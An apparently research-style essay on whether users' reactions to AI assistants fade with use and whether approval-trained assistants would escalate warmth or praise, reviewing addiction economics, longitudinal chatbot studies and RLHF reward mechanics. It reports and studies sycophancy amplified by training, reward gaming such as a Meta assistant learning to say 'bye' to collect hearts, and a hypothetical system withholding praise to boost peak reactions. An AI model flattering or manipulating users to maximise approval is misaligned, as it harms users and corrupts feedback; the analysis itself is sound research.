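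Baucells and Sarin consider a person who wants the single most pleasurable moment instead of the greatest total pleasure. With a budget of 100 units, the best plan is to consume 26, go without for several periods to build up a craving, and consume the remaining 74 at the end. Pleasure then peaks at 12, compared with 10 if the person saves everything for the last period. A system rewarded only for its user's best reaction could similarly earn more reward by withholding praise.

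### When foresight doesn't prevent escalation

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argue that people can foresee all the consequences of a habit and still consume more and more. Their examples of addiction include cocaine, cigarettes, work, music and television.

The theory distinguishes tolerance from reinforcement, while the escalation argument conflates them. Tolerance, which corresponds to a fading reaction, means that a given amount satisfies a person less if they have consumed more in the past. Reinforcement, which corresponds to escalation, means that consuming more now leads them to consume more later. Becker and Murphy count only reinforcement as addiction.

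In their model, past consumption builds up a stock, *S*, which wears off at a rate *δ*. Current consumption is *c*, and *σ* measures how impatient the person is. Consumption now leads to more consumption later if

$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS}$$

The term *α*꜀ₛ is the amount by which a larger stock raises the benefit of consuming a little more, so it plays the same role as the marginal-return condition above. The opposing term, −*α*ₛₛ, measures how fast the harm from each addition to the stock grows as the stock gets larger. A forward-looking person weighs that harm, so for them a higher return to consumption is "necessary but is by no means sufficient" for addiction. Someone who ignores the future completely has an infinite *σ* and doesn't weigh the harm, so a higher return is enough. The same is true of the short-sighted system in the illustration.

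If the effect of the stock is strong enough, consumption has a tipping point. Someone who starts above it consumes more and more, perhaps until they reach a high plateau, while someone who starts below it eventually stops. Becker and Murphy think this explains why people tend to smoke either a lot or not at all, and why few people regularly use small amounts of cocaine. Alcohol is different, presumably because many people don't find it addictive. If praise worked like this, a modest average rise in praise across an assistant's users could conceal a steep rise for a few users and no rise for many.

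The comparison with assistants is imperfect, however, because in Becker and Murphy's theory the same person chooses how much to consume, enjoys it and bears the later harm. An assistant chooses how much to praise the novelist, but she bears the harm, which affects the assistant only if it lowers the assistant's reward. Her foresight helps only if she can control the amount of praise, for instance by telling the assistant to be less effusive.

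### Changing the subject instead

The model also shows how much variety helps. Suppose the assistant can praise either the novelist's dialogue or her plotting. She has a separate standard for each, and the standard for the unused kind falls by a fifth each round. If the assistant alternates between them at an intensity of 10, each standard soon settles at about 4.4 just before that kind of praise is used again. Her reaction then stays at about 5.6 a round, whereas repeating one kind drives it towards zero. Rotating three kinds of praise gives 7.4 a round, and rotating five gives 8.8.

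The alternative doesn't have to be as good as the favourite. Suppose praise for her plotting would take the same effort but bring a reaction of only 6, even when fresh. A short-sighted system would praise her dialogue for three rounds, getting 10, 8 and 6.4, and switch to plotting in the fourth, when dialogue would bring only 5.1. The system can do this without planning, as long as it has an alternative and tries it often enough to learn that it works.

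But the calculation assumes that she doesn't miss whatever is absent. If a round without praise for her dialogue disappoints her by the full height of her standard for dialogue, she gains 5.6 and loses 5.6 in every round, so alternating has no net benefit. As with the fixed total, if disappointments count, a standard that rises and then returns to its starting level produces no reaction overall.

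Baucells and Sarin's results depend on the same assumption. In one example, a person chooses on each of ten evenings between a favourite dinner, which is affected by past consumption, and an alternative, which isn't. If the favourite causes satiation but no rising standard, the best plan is to alternate between the two for eight evenings and eat the favourite on the last two. If it creates a rising standard but no satiation, the best plan is to eat the favourite every evening, because going without it would hurt. With both effects, the best plan is to alternate at first and eat only the favourite from the seventh evening. When the person can also choose the quantity, the best plan in the model is to alternate between two goods in growing amounts, so consumption becomes both more varied and stronger.

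For most kinds of comment, users of AI assistants are probably more like a diner who has had enough of one dish than one who has come to expect it. A user who gets a sharp remark about her plot is unlikely to miss the usual remark about her dialogue. General warmth may be different. A user who has had an enthusiastic greeting every morning for a year might well notice its absence, and changing the subject wouldn't make up for it.

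### Recommenders that can only choose

A recommender system, such as the one that picks the next video on a streaming site, chooses among existing items and can't adjust how intense they are. Curmei and colleagues used three simple models from psychology to simulate how such systems would interact with users whose tastes change. They didn't test the models against data from real users.

Their model of hedonic adaptation offers no incentive to escalate. A user's tastes drift back towards a fixed baseline at a steady rate whatever the system recommends, so the system gains nothing by holding back or pushing harder. In the illustration, by contrast, the standard rises because of what the assistant did earlier.

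A model based on surprise is much less stable. Users come to like content that is better than they expected and dislike content that is worse, where the expectation is an average of their past ratings. Suppose that a system always recommends the item with the highest predicted rating. The user likes the first item, so the system keeps showing it, and each showing strengthens the taste for it. Once the user's expectations catch up, one slightly disappointing round is enough to reverse the taste. Because expectations fall more slowly than ratings, every following round disappoints too. The user ends up bored with everything until another item happens to be better than expected, and the cycle starts again. Recommenders that chose the top-predicted item less consistently produced milder swings. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles, and they suggest that the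 pattern may reflect a weakness in the model.

Their remaining model is mere exposure, in which tastes move towards whatever the user sees. For this model, they built a recommender that suggests only items in the direction the user's tastes have just moved. It got higher ratings and more varied viewing than a standard recommender, but did so by continually shifting the user's tastes, which they consider arguably undesirable. Variety is usually a gentler response to a fading reaction than stronger outputs, but a system can also produce variety by changing the user's tastes.

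### The limited supply of surprise

Newness would have a limit even if people never tired of anything. In *Suspense and Surprise*, Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) ask how a novelist or a sports league should reveal information to entertain an audience. They define a moment as suspenseful if the audience's beliefs are about to change a lot, and surprising if they have just done so. They assume the audience updates its beliefs correctly after each piece of news.

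Suppose that a murder mystery has two equally likely suspects. However the writer arranges the clues, the expected squared changes in the reader's beliefs add up to the same total by the time the murderer is known. Ely and colleagues call this a "budget of variance". The writer can spread it over the book but can't enlarge it, because a reader who is already nearly certain has little left to learn. If *W* is the budget, *T* the number of chapters and *u* the function that turns a chapter's variance into enjoyment, the greatest possible suspense is

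$$T\,u\!\left(\frac{W}{T}\right)$$

In their main version, *u* is the square root, so a book with four times as many chapters has only twice the total suspense and half as much in each chapter. The greatest possible surprise grows at the same rate when there are many chapters.

Spreading suspense evenly requires plot twists that become larger and rarer. In a ten-chapter book, their formulas give the second chapter a 15 per cent chance of a twist, which would typically cut the leading suspect's apparent probability of guilt from 66 per cent to 28. A twist in the last chapter would cut it from 97 per cent to zero, but has less than a 3 per cent chance of happening. The reader's suspense stays constant even as the twists get larger, so counting the most dramatic moments would wrongly suggest that suspense was rising.

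There is some evidence that audiences respond to suspense and surprise as the theory defines them. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) reports that the definition explained people's feelings in a card game based on blackjack. In *Unscripted Drama* (2020), Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues analysed nearly 50,000 minutes of television audience figures for English Premier League football and found that suspense and surprise both helped explain how many people were watching. They also found an effect of shock, which they define as the gap between the current odds and the odds before the match.

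Surprise is also hard to sustain for anyone rewarded for it one item at a time. A writer can surprise readers with a final twist only if some of her books have none. Each dull book looks as if a twist would have improved it, but if she adds one to every book, readers learn to ignore the early clues and the twists stop working. Similarly, if a sports channel repeated only matches with dramatic comebacks, its viewers would learn to expect the comeback. To keep surprising people, both have to accept some poor reactions on purpose, but a system trained to improve the reaction to each separate output isn't rewarded for doing that. Ely and colleagues suspect that competition makes the problem worse, since each rival is under pressure to cut the dull parts first.

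## Do people's reactions to AI assistants fade with use?

People's enjoyment of a friendly assistant fades a little over a month of regular use, while their judgements of an assistant's usefulness mostly hold steady or rise. Some people become more attached to an assistant as they enjoy it less. Researchers have only recently begun to follow the same people through repeated conversations. Their results conflict in places, partly because they asked about different reactions over very different lengths of time.

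### A month with a warm or a cold assistant

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and personal. The warmest version made jokes, expressed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and wrote as if it wanted a closer relationship with the user. Half the participants discussed their feelings and personal lives, and the other half debated British policy. In a separate study, 1,506 people used one of the versions for a single session and answered more questions a month later.

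To control the warmth precisely, the team used a steering vector. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. From nearly 16,000 examples that each paired a warm reply with a cold one, the team trained another list of numbers, which makes warm replies more likely when added to the model's own:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here *h* is the model's internal state at one stage of its processing, *v* is the steering vector, and λ is the strength, which the team set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The model behaves as usual at zero and becomes colder at negative strengths. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the model seemed steadily warmer as the strength rose, with little loss of coherence.

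Steering also keeps an assistant's manner more stable than written instructions do, so each person reacted to much the same style throughout the month. When the team simulated users who asked the assistant to change its style, models with only written instructions shifted by around four points on a ten-point scale, and steered models by less than a quarter of a point. But the warmer versions were also more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with the user, so some of the reaction to warmth may be a reaction to flattery.

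After each conversation, people rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the assistant was. Every Friday they also answered questions about their attachment to it. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, in points out of 100.

| Reaction | Warm minus cold, average | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | +7.4 | Difference fell from 11 to 4 |
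| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Fell by 0.12 a session with warm versions |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 a week, slightly faster with warm versions |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 a week, slightly faster with warm versions |

### Why the warm versions lost their advantage

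The warm versions lost 62 per cent of their advantage in engagingness over twenty sessions, but boredom with them accounts for less than half of that loss. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or 3.2 points between the first session and the twentieth, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points a session, or 3.6 points in total.

A three-point fall in a month is small compared with the 12-point drop over three brief viewings of a painting in the experiment mentioned earlier.

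Both slopes could arise because people's expectations change. People who talk to a warm assistant would come to expect warmth and enjoy it less, while people who talk to a cold one would stop expecting warmth and mind the coldness less. But people may also have learned how to get more interesting answers out of the cold versions. Swapping some people's assistants at the end of the month would have helped distinguish these explanations. If warm conversation raises people's standards, those who moved from a warm version to a cold one should have found it less engaging than people who started with the cold version did on their first day.

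The shrinking difference also doesn't show whether users who have adapted would respond to extra warmth. In the simplest model from the previous section, the reaction to constant praise fades towards the reaction to no praise, but one more unit of praise always adds the same amount. To learn whether adaptation changes how strongly people respond to added warmth, researchers would have to increase the warmth partway through a study, and Kirk and colleagues kept it fixed for each person.

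### Feelings or the use of the scale?

The results from Kirk and colleagues count against the idea that people simply became stricter raters. The same people rated engagingness and helpfulness after the same conversations, on the same sort of scale, so greater overall strictness should have lowered both ratings. It also can't explain why people with cold assistants rated them as more engaging as the month went on.

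People could still have changed how they used the word "engaging" in particular. Someone who has talked to a witty assistant for weeks may keep the top of the scale for something wittier. The mood ratings partly check for this, because they don't ask about the assistant. People who had emotional conversations rated their mood just before and just after each one. The warm versions improved their mood more than the cold ones did, but the difference shrank over the month. So at least part of the decline in engagingness is probably a change in feeling.

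Helpfulness ratings from people who discussed their emotions fell by 0.28 points a session relative to ratings from people who debated policy. Perhaps advice about the same troubles becomes repetitive sooner than a series of policy debates does. Emotional conversations were also 2.6 points more engaging at first, but that difference disappeared during the month.

### The most appealing strength

People preferred a moderately warm assistant to a very warm one. Engagingness, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth strength of about 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. Among the 100 released models they also tested, warmth rose between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model was equivalent to a strength of about 0.3.

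Beyond a moderate level, more warmth made the reaction worse. This limits premise 3 of the escalation argument, which is that stronger or newer outputs restore the reaction. The curve fitted to the ratings also implies that the most engaging level of warmth fell over the month, because the benefit of warmth shrank, rather than rising as people got used to it. This compares different people who each knew one version, so it doesn't prove that an individual user comes to want less warmth.

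### Missing an assistant that people enjoy less

Attachment developed differently from enjoyment. The main measure of attachment was a weekly rating of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Kirk and colleagues treat this sadness as a sign of wanting rather than liking. The ratings rose in every group, and more steeply with the warm versions.

Most of the rise came in the final week, however, when "finished" meant for good rather than until Monday, as it had on the first three Fridays. The ratings may therefore reflect the approaching end of the study more than a desire that grew week by week.

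The team also looked at behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the assistant or leave at once. The pay was the same either way, and saying goodbye took longer. Still, 44 per cent chose to say goodbye, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had had only one session. Some of this was probably politeness, since people with the coldest version often said goodbye too, and the average difference between warm and cold versions wasn't significant.

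People who had talked to a warm version of the AI rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one. In the single-session study, the researchers found no such effect a month later.

The averages hide large differences between people, so the team also estimated how each person's liking (their combined ratings for likeability and engagingness) and sadness changed over the month.

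| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23 per cent whose liking fell while their sadness rose have attracted the most concern, because people with an addiction can also keep wanting something they no longer enjoy. But the classification depends only on the direction of each change, so a person whose liking fell very slightly counts the same as one who grew thoroughly bored. The figure also includes people who talked to the cold versions. Kirk and colleagues estimate that using a warm version instead of a cold one puts about four more people in every hundred in this category, so most of the people in it would probably have been there with a cold assistant too. The difference was larger, at about nine in a hundred, between people who had emotional conversations with a warm version and those who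 debated politics with a cold one.

The table also shows that 59 per cent of participants came to like their assistant more. So premise 1 of the escalation argument, that people's reactions to the same output fade, was false for most of them, at least over one month and on this measure.

### No benefit to well-being

A month with a warm assistant made no detectable difference to people's mental health or social lives. The team measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, general well-being and social connection with standard questionnaires before and after the month. The estimated effect of warmth on emotional health was zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any benefit or harm to the average person must have been very small. People's mood improved after each conversation, but these improvements didn't accumulate.

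People who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional group was no worse off than people who had only a single session, while the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations take up time people could spend better, rather than harming people directly. The comparison with single-session participants is less secure than the others, because the team didn't assign people randomly between the two studies.

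In a smaller experiment, Guingrich and Graziano (2025, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika also had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships compared with the word games. However, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had affected their social lives more.

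### Feeling understood

Participants' sense of being understood fell in the British experiment but rose in another large one. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 1,364 Americans into four groups. Three groups discussed personal problems with an assistant every other day for three weeks, while the fourth had no assistant. One group's assistant was sycophantic and supported the user's views, the second group's stayed neutral, and the third group's questioned the user and offered counterarguments.

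People felt more understood by the sycophantic assistant than by the neutral one from the start, and the feeling grew over the three weeks, even though the sycophantic assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations. The feeling also grew with the neutral assistant, but more slowly. Other ratings after each session, such as mood and certainty, stayed flat or fell slightly.

Warmth and flattery can't fully explain why the two experiments had different results, because participants' sense of being understood fell even with the cold versions in one and rose even with the neutral assistant in the other. But the conversations also differed, since everyone who used an assistant in the American study brought a personal problem, while half of the British participants debated policy with an assistant that argued for one side. The British measure was also broader, since it included feeling connected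 to the assistant.

The timing of the questions may also matter. Ibrahim and colleagues asked after every conversation, while the British team asked only on Fridays, after people had had five conversations. If feeling understood grows for a few days and then fades, the British team would have missed much of the growth. The American participants also had only about ten conversations, half as many as the British participants, with a day off after each. In the song experiments, pauses much shorter than a day helped keep enjoyment up.

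In a smaller study, people also came to see assistants as more empathetic. For *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to discuss personal matters with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. Another 60 people used AI as they normally would. Ratings of the assistant's empathy rose by 35 per cent in the first group and 9 per cent in the second. Many of those whose ratings rose said they had expected little or no emotional intelligence from a machine, so part of the rise may have been pleasant surprise, which should fade as people come to expect more.

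Repeated conversations with an assistant may also raise people's standards for other people. In the American study, the sycophantic group rated its satisfaction with real-world social interactions at an average of 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with others. The sycophantic group felt nearly as understood by the assistant as by people, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that this comparison accounted for 41 per cent of the effect on satisfaction. If they are right, people may get used to being easily understood and become less satisfied with their friends and family, without rating the assistant any lower.

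### Learning what an assistant is good for

Ratings of usefulness tend to rise in the early days of use. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 992 people who discussed relationships with an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Their ratings of its competence and usefulness each rose by 0.14 points a session. Their sense of closeness to it rose by 0.15 points a session, or about 0.6 points over the five days, from a starting average of a little under 4. They also reported more intimate conversations and became more willing to act on the advice.

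Some people's assistants had information about them from earlier conversations or a survey, but closeness and usefulness rose just as fast without it. Ratings of how appropriate the replies were didn't change over the week, which makes it less likely that people simply became more generous raters. The stable helpfulness ratings in the British experiment are the same kind of evidence.

*Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024) suggests that an AI assistant's usefulness can outlast its novelty. In the study, 12 people with scientific or technical expertise used an AI tool ten times over three weeks to help them write opening tweets that would interest the public in a technical subject. On average, they took about four sessions to become familiar with the tool, and they rated it 12 per cent more useful afterwards. Most of the gain came from a feature that let them edit the tool's instructions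 to the language model. As they learned to use it, they got output that suited them better.

A chatbot can also improve by learning about its user. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people an emotional-support chatbot that remembered past conversations and adjusted its guidance in response to feedback. Over 14 days and 1,093 sessions, people's ratings of its help rose. They didn't use it noticeably more or less often, but their messages got shorter, which could mean they were losing interest or that the chatbot needed less explanation. Some found its advice repetitive.

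None of these gains contradicts hedonic adaptation. If someone gets better answers in the third week than in the first, their rating can rise even if each answer pleases them less than it would have at first. Ratings don't always rise, though. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports no significant change over time in how useful people found a chatbot that coached them to exercise, but the researchers varied how empathetic the chatbot was during the study, which may have hidden a trend.

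### When people can stop

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to keep talking to an assistant. The ratings therefore include people who might otherwise have quit, but participants' continued use reveals little about whether they wanted to continue. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that their average daily use hardly changed. But the researchers had asked for at least five minutes a day, and people averaged 5.3. Those who used text instead of voice averaged 4.4.

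People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study, after the researchers controlled for their initial loneliness and dependence. Participants chose how much extra time to spend with it, so this doesn't establish that the extra use caused either result. People who are becoming lonelier may turn to a chatbot more.

People who chose a companion app and can freely leave it provide a better test of wanting. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who still used them, the number who described them as companions had risen from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots heavily at the start also tended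 to use them more than others did a year later.

These results show that not everyone loses interest after a year of use, but they can't show what happens to the average user. The 743 people who never answered the second survey may include many who lost interest. Of those who did answer, slightly less than half (217) described chatbots as companions. The study also didn't measure how much people enjoyed each conversation, so those who stayed might have enjoyed the chatbot less while wanting it just as much.

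### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways that could change the direction of a trend.

| Study | Length and frequency | Conversations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks, every weekday | Feelings or British policy | Colder versions, and a separate single-session study |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks, every other day | Personal problems | Neutral and challenging assistants, and no assistant |
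| Chandra and colleagues | 5 weeks, daily | Personal and emotional matters | People who used AI as usual |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days, daily | Relationship advice | An assistant with no personal information |
| Long and colleagues | 3 weeks, ten sessions | Writing tweets | Each person's own early sessions |

The most important difference between the studies is probably their length. The study by Akbulut and colleagues would fit into the first week of the British experiment, and was only slightly longer than the time people needed to get used to the writing tool. Ratings may rise while people discover what an assistant can do, and their pleasure in its manner may fade later. Psychologists have found a similar pattern with unfamiliar music and food, which people often come to like more before they tire of them. No study covered here measured the same reactions often enough, and for long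 enough, to confirm this pattern for assistants.

How people's reactions change with use also depends on the assistant's style. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the warm versions became less engaging with use and the cold ones became more engaging. The assistant in the five-day study may have been closer to the cold versions. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that it sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they rewrote its instructions to prevent this before the main study.

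Some studies also lack a comparison that could show why ratings changed. In the five-day study, everyone used an assistant and discussed a new topic each day, so the topics may have contributed to the rise. Chandra and colleagues had a comparison group, but it started out more satisfied with AI than the group asked to talk to an assistant every day (3.73 versus 3.41 on a five-point scale). The daily-chat group therefore had more room to improve. After adjusting for this, the researchers still found that group 0.58 points more satisfied than the comparison group, with no evidence that the difference grew or shrank over the weeks.

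Dropout can make an assistant look better than it is, because bored people are more likely to leave. About a quarter of participants left the study by Chandra and colleagues, enough to affect the results. In the five-day study, dropout can't plausibly explain the growing closeness. Of the 1,107 people who began, 115 are missing from the analysis. To cancel out the rise among the other 992, the missing people's sense of closeness would have had to fall by about 1.3 points a session, or more than five points in total, from a starting average of about four. In the British experiment, 91 per cent of those who had at least one conversation stayed until the end, and people with warm assistants were no more likely to leave than people with cold ones.

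### Which reactions fade?

The evidence of decline is strongest for how engaging people find a warm assistant and how much it improves their mood. The decline is small, and many people don't show it. Judgements of helpfulness usually stay steady, and they can rise while a person is learning to use the assistant or the assistant is adapting to them. People tend to become more attached to an assistant over time, although the evidence that attachment leads them to come back is weaker. It is unclear whether people come to feel more or less understood.

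Premise 1 is therefore too broad for assistants, because it treats all reactions alike. If the novelist clicks the thumbs-up because a comment helped her fix a scene, these studies give little reason to expect her to click less often after a month. If she clicks because the assistant is charming, she may click somewhat less often over time. If she has come to miss it at weekends, she may open it more often on Monday while enjoying it less, so a developer who counted only her visits would miss the decline in her ratings.

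## What does adaptation predict for assistants trained on approval?

If the novelist's ratings of every possible answer fall by the same three points, the same answer still ranks highest. So whether faded reactions reach the system as reward, as premise 2 of the escalation argument claims, depends on how developers turn reactions into comparisons between answers.

### Single ratings and choices between answers

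A general fall in ratings of single answers, such as thumbs-ups, does no harm by itself. But it can bias a reward model if people who have adapted receive different answers from people who haven't.

Suppose newcomers click the thumbs-up on 10 per cent of answers and long-standing users on 6 per cent, and neither group cares whether an answer is warm or plain. The two groups receive equal numbers of answers, but 80 per cent of answers to newcomers are warm, compared with 20 per cent of answers to long-standing users. Warm answers then get a thumbs-up 9.2 per cent of the time and plain ones 6.8 per cent. A reward model that doesn't distinguish between the groups will score warm answers higher, even though neither group prefers them.

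Meta had a similar problem with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Models trained to predict users' reactions could therefore do well by recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging the answer.

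Choices between two answers avoid this problem because the same person sees both at the same moment. The formula in the first section that links scores to choices, called the Bradley-Terry model, ignores anything added to both scores. If the novelist's reaction is the intensity of the praise minus her adaptation level, the adaptation level therefore cancels:

$$(x_1 - A) - (x_2 - A) = x_1 - x_2$$

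Her enjoyment of both answers may have collapsed, but her choices would look the same as in the first week.

### When her choices do change

The adaptation level cancels only if it lowers both reactions by the same amount. The table shows the chance that the novelist picks praise of intensity 3 over praise of intensity 2 under each of the three invented reaction formulas from the section on stronger and newer outputs.

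| Her reaction | Chance with a low standard | Chance with a high standard |
|---|---|---|
| Simple subtraction, $x - A$ | 0.73 (*A* = 0) | 0.73 (*A* = 2) |
| Diminishing returns, $1 - e^{-(x-A)}$ | 0.52 (*A* = 0) | 0.65 (*A* = 2) |
| Ratio, $x/A$ | 0.73 (*A* = 1) | 0.56 (*A* = 4) |

With diminishing returns and a standard of 0, her reactions to the two answers are 0.95 and 0.86, so she only slightly prefers the stronger one. With a standard of 2, her reactions are 0.63 and 0, and she chooses the stronger answer much more often. With the ratio, a higher standard makes her care less about the difference, and her choices become closer to random.

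As people adapt, their choices between answers can therefore make a reward model value strength more, less or the same. Which happens depends on people, so developers would have to measure it.

### How a small shift grows in training

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe how a lasting change in raters would affect an assistant trained on their choices. They offer a hypothesis without data, and it concerns distressed raters rather than bored ones, but their algebra also applies to adaptation. If a fraction *f* of the choices come from raters whose chance of picking an answer has changed by *δ*, the average chance changes by *fδ*. Random errors tend to cancel out as developers collect more choices, but a shift in one direction doesn't.

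Suppose reactions have diminishing returns, and one rater in five has a standard of 2 while the others have a standard of 0. The average chance of picking the stronger answer rises from 0.52 to 0.55. In a reward model that fits these choices exactly, the gap between the two answers' scores grows from 0.09 to 0.19.

The last stage of training magnifies the gap, even with the usual penalty for differing too much from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the ideal result of training is

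$$\frac{P(\text{stronger})}{P(\text{milder})} = e^{(r_{\text{stronger}} - r_{\text{milder}})/\lambda}$$

where *λ* is the strength of the penalty. With a *λ* of 0.1, the assistant gives the stronger answer 2.4 times as often as the milder one if none of the raters have adapted, and 6.8 times as often if one in five has. Real training only approximates this ideal, and the effect is smaller with a heavier penalty. If reactions followed the ratio formula instead, adapted raters would reduce the assistant's preference for strength.

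### Scores within a group of answers

Some training methods remove more of the effect. Nie and colleagues used a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the assistant writes several answers to the same request and learns from how each one compares with the others. In the usual form of the method, training replaces each answer's score *r* with

$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

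Suppose the assistant writes an effusive comment, a specific one and a flat one, and each score matches the rating the novelist would give.

| Change in the novelist | Scores (effusive, specific, flat) | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None, first week | 9, 7, 5 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| All ratings three points lower | 6, 4, 2 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| All reactions a quarter as strong | 6, 5.5, 5 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
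| Tired of effusiveness only | 6, 7, 5 | 0, 1.22, −1.22 |

Subtracting the mean removes any loss that the answers share, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any general weakening. Only adaptation to a particular feature affects training. In this example, it favours the specific comment, which changes the subject rather than increasing the strength.

The division also cancels the two exceptions from the earlier table if her reaction is the whole reward. With diminishing returns, a higher standard multiplies every gap between answers by the same factor, and with the ratio formula it divides every gap by the same factor. But developers often combine approval with other scores, such as a penalty for exaggeration. If they normalise only the total, a change in the size of her reactions changes their weight relative to the penalty. Adaptation can then still make stronger praise worthwhile.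 Some versions of the method leave out the division and remove only the shared loss.

What adaptation predicts therefore depends on how developers collect and use feedback. The next four sections each take one arrangement.

### A reward model built from first impressions

If developers build a reward model from people's first impressions and never retrain it, the assistant should be too charming at first, and the charm should wear off as people use it. But the assistant shouldn't keep getting more charming, because the reward model isn't trained on users' later boredom.

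Kirk and colleagues also argue that short-term preferences, like those typically used in training, "systematically overestimate" people's long-term approval of warm behaviour. In their trial, users found the warm versions more engaging at first, but the gap shrank so much that a reward model trained on the first session would give warmth nearly three times the weight that users gave it by the end.

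In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another Meta team (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant on momentary reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot gave a heart-shaped "Love" reaction to about one message in a thousand, and the team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get one. They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight this score had alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on live users.

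| | No weight | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with no weight | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. It also learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. These changes fit the prediction of too much initial charm. But Han and colleagues don't report whether the extra hearts became rarer as people got used to the new tone, so the results don't show whether the charm fades.

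Flattery can also increase during training without any adaptation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training harder against a fixed reward produces more of whatever the highest-scoring answers have in common. They tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's reply. On about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, agreeing with the user scored higher on average than correcting them. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest. A developer who sees flattery rise during training therefore can't conclude that raters have tired of milder answers.

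The prediction about fading would be wrong if experienced users rated the charming assistant as far above a plainer one as newcomers did. The prediction about escalation would be wrong if outputs grew more intense with each release even though the developer had not changed the reward model or the strength of training.

### Fresh feedback at every release

If a developer collects new judgements from regular users before each release, those users' adaptation can affect training. Each version could raise users' standards, and the next round of feedback could then favour stronger answers. Answers could keep getting stronger from version to version, but only if adapted users choose stronger ones more often, as they do in the diminishing-returns example.

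Nie and colleagues describe a long series of such rounds, in which Meta developed 15 versions of its character model between January 2024 and April 2025, with new preference data along the way. The share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 per cent. This rise could be escalation, but it could also be a correction, since the share of answers that lectured the user fell from about 25 per cent to under 18 per cent.

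Other changes didn't last. Emoji use rose sharply around versions 11 and 12, and the team brought it down by changing the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data. This is a counterexample to premise 4, that nothing stops the system.

The team's older reward models also became less accurate. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5 per cent of the annotators' choices from that month's batch but only 57.5 per cent of those from December, where guessing would get 50 per cent. After the team added newer data, including December's, accuracy on the December choices rose to 74.2 per cent. These figures are for choices about existing conversations. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, the September model did little better than chance on the December batch.

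Rising standards could explain the decline, but so could new versions of the assistant, new features and different requests. The updated reward model predicted the September choices as accurately as the December ones, which would be surprising if the annotators had reversed their preferences between similar answers.

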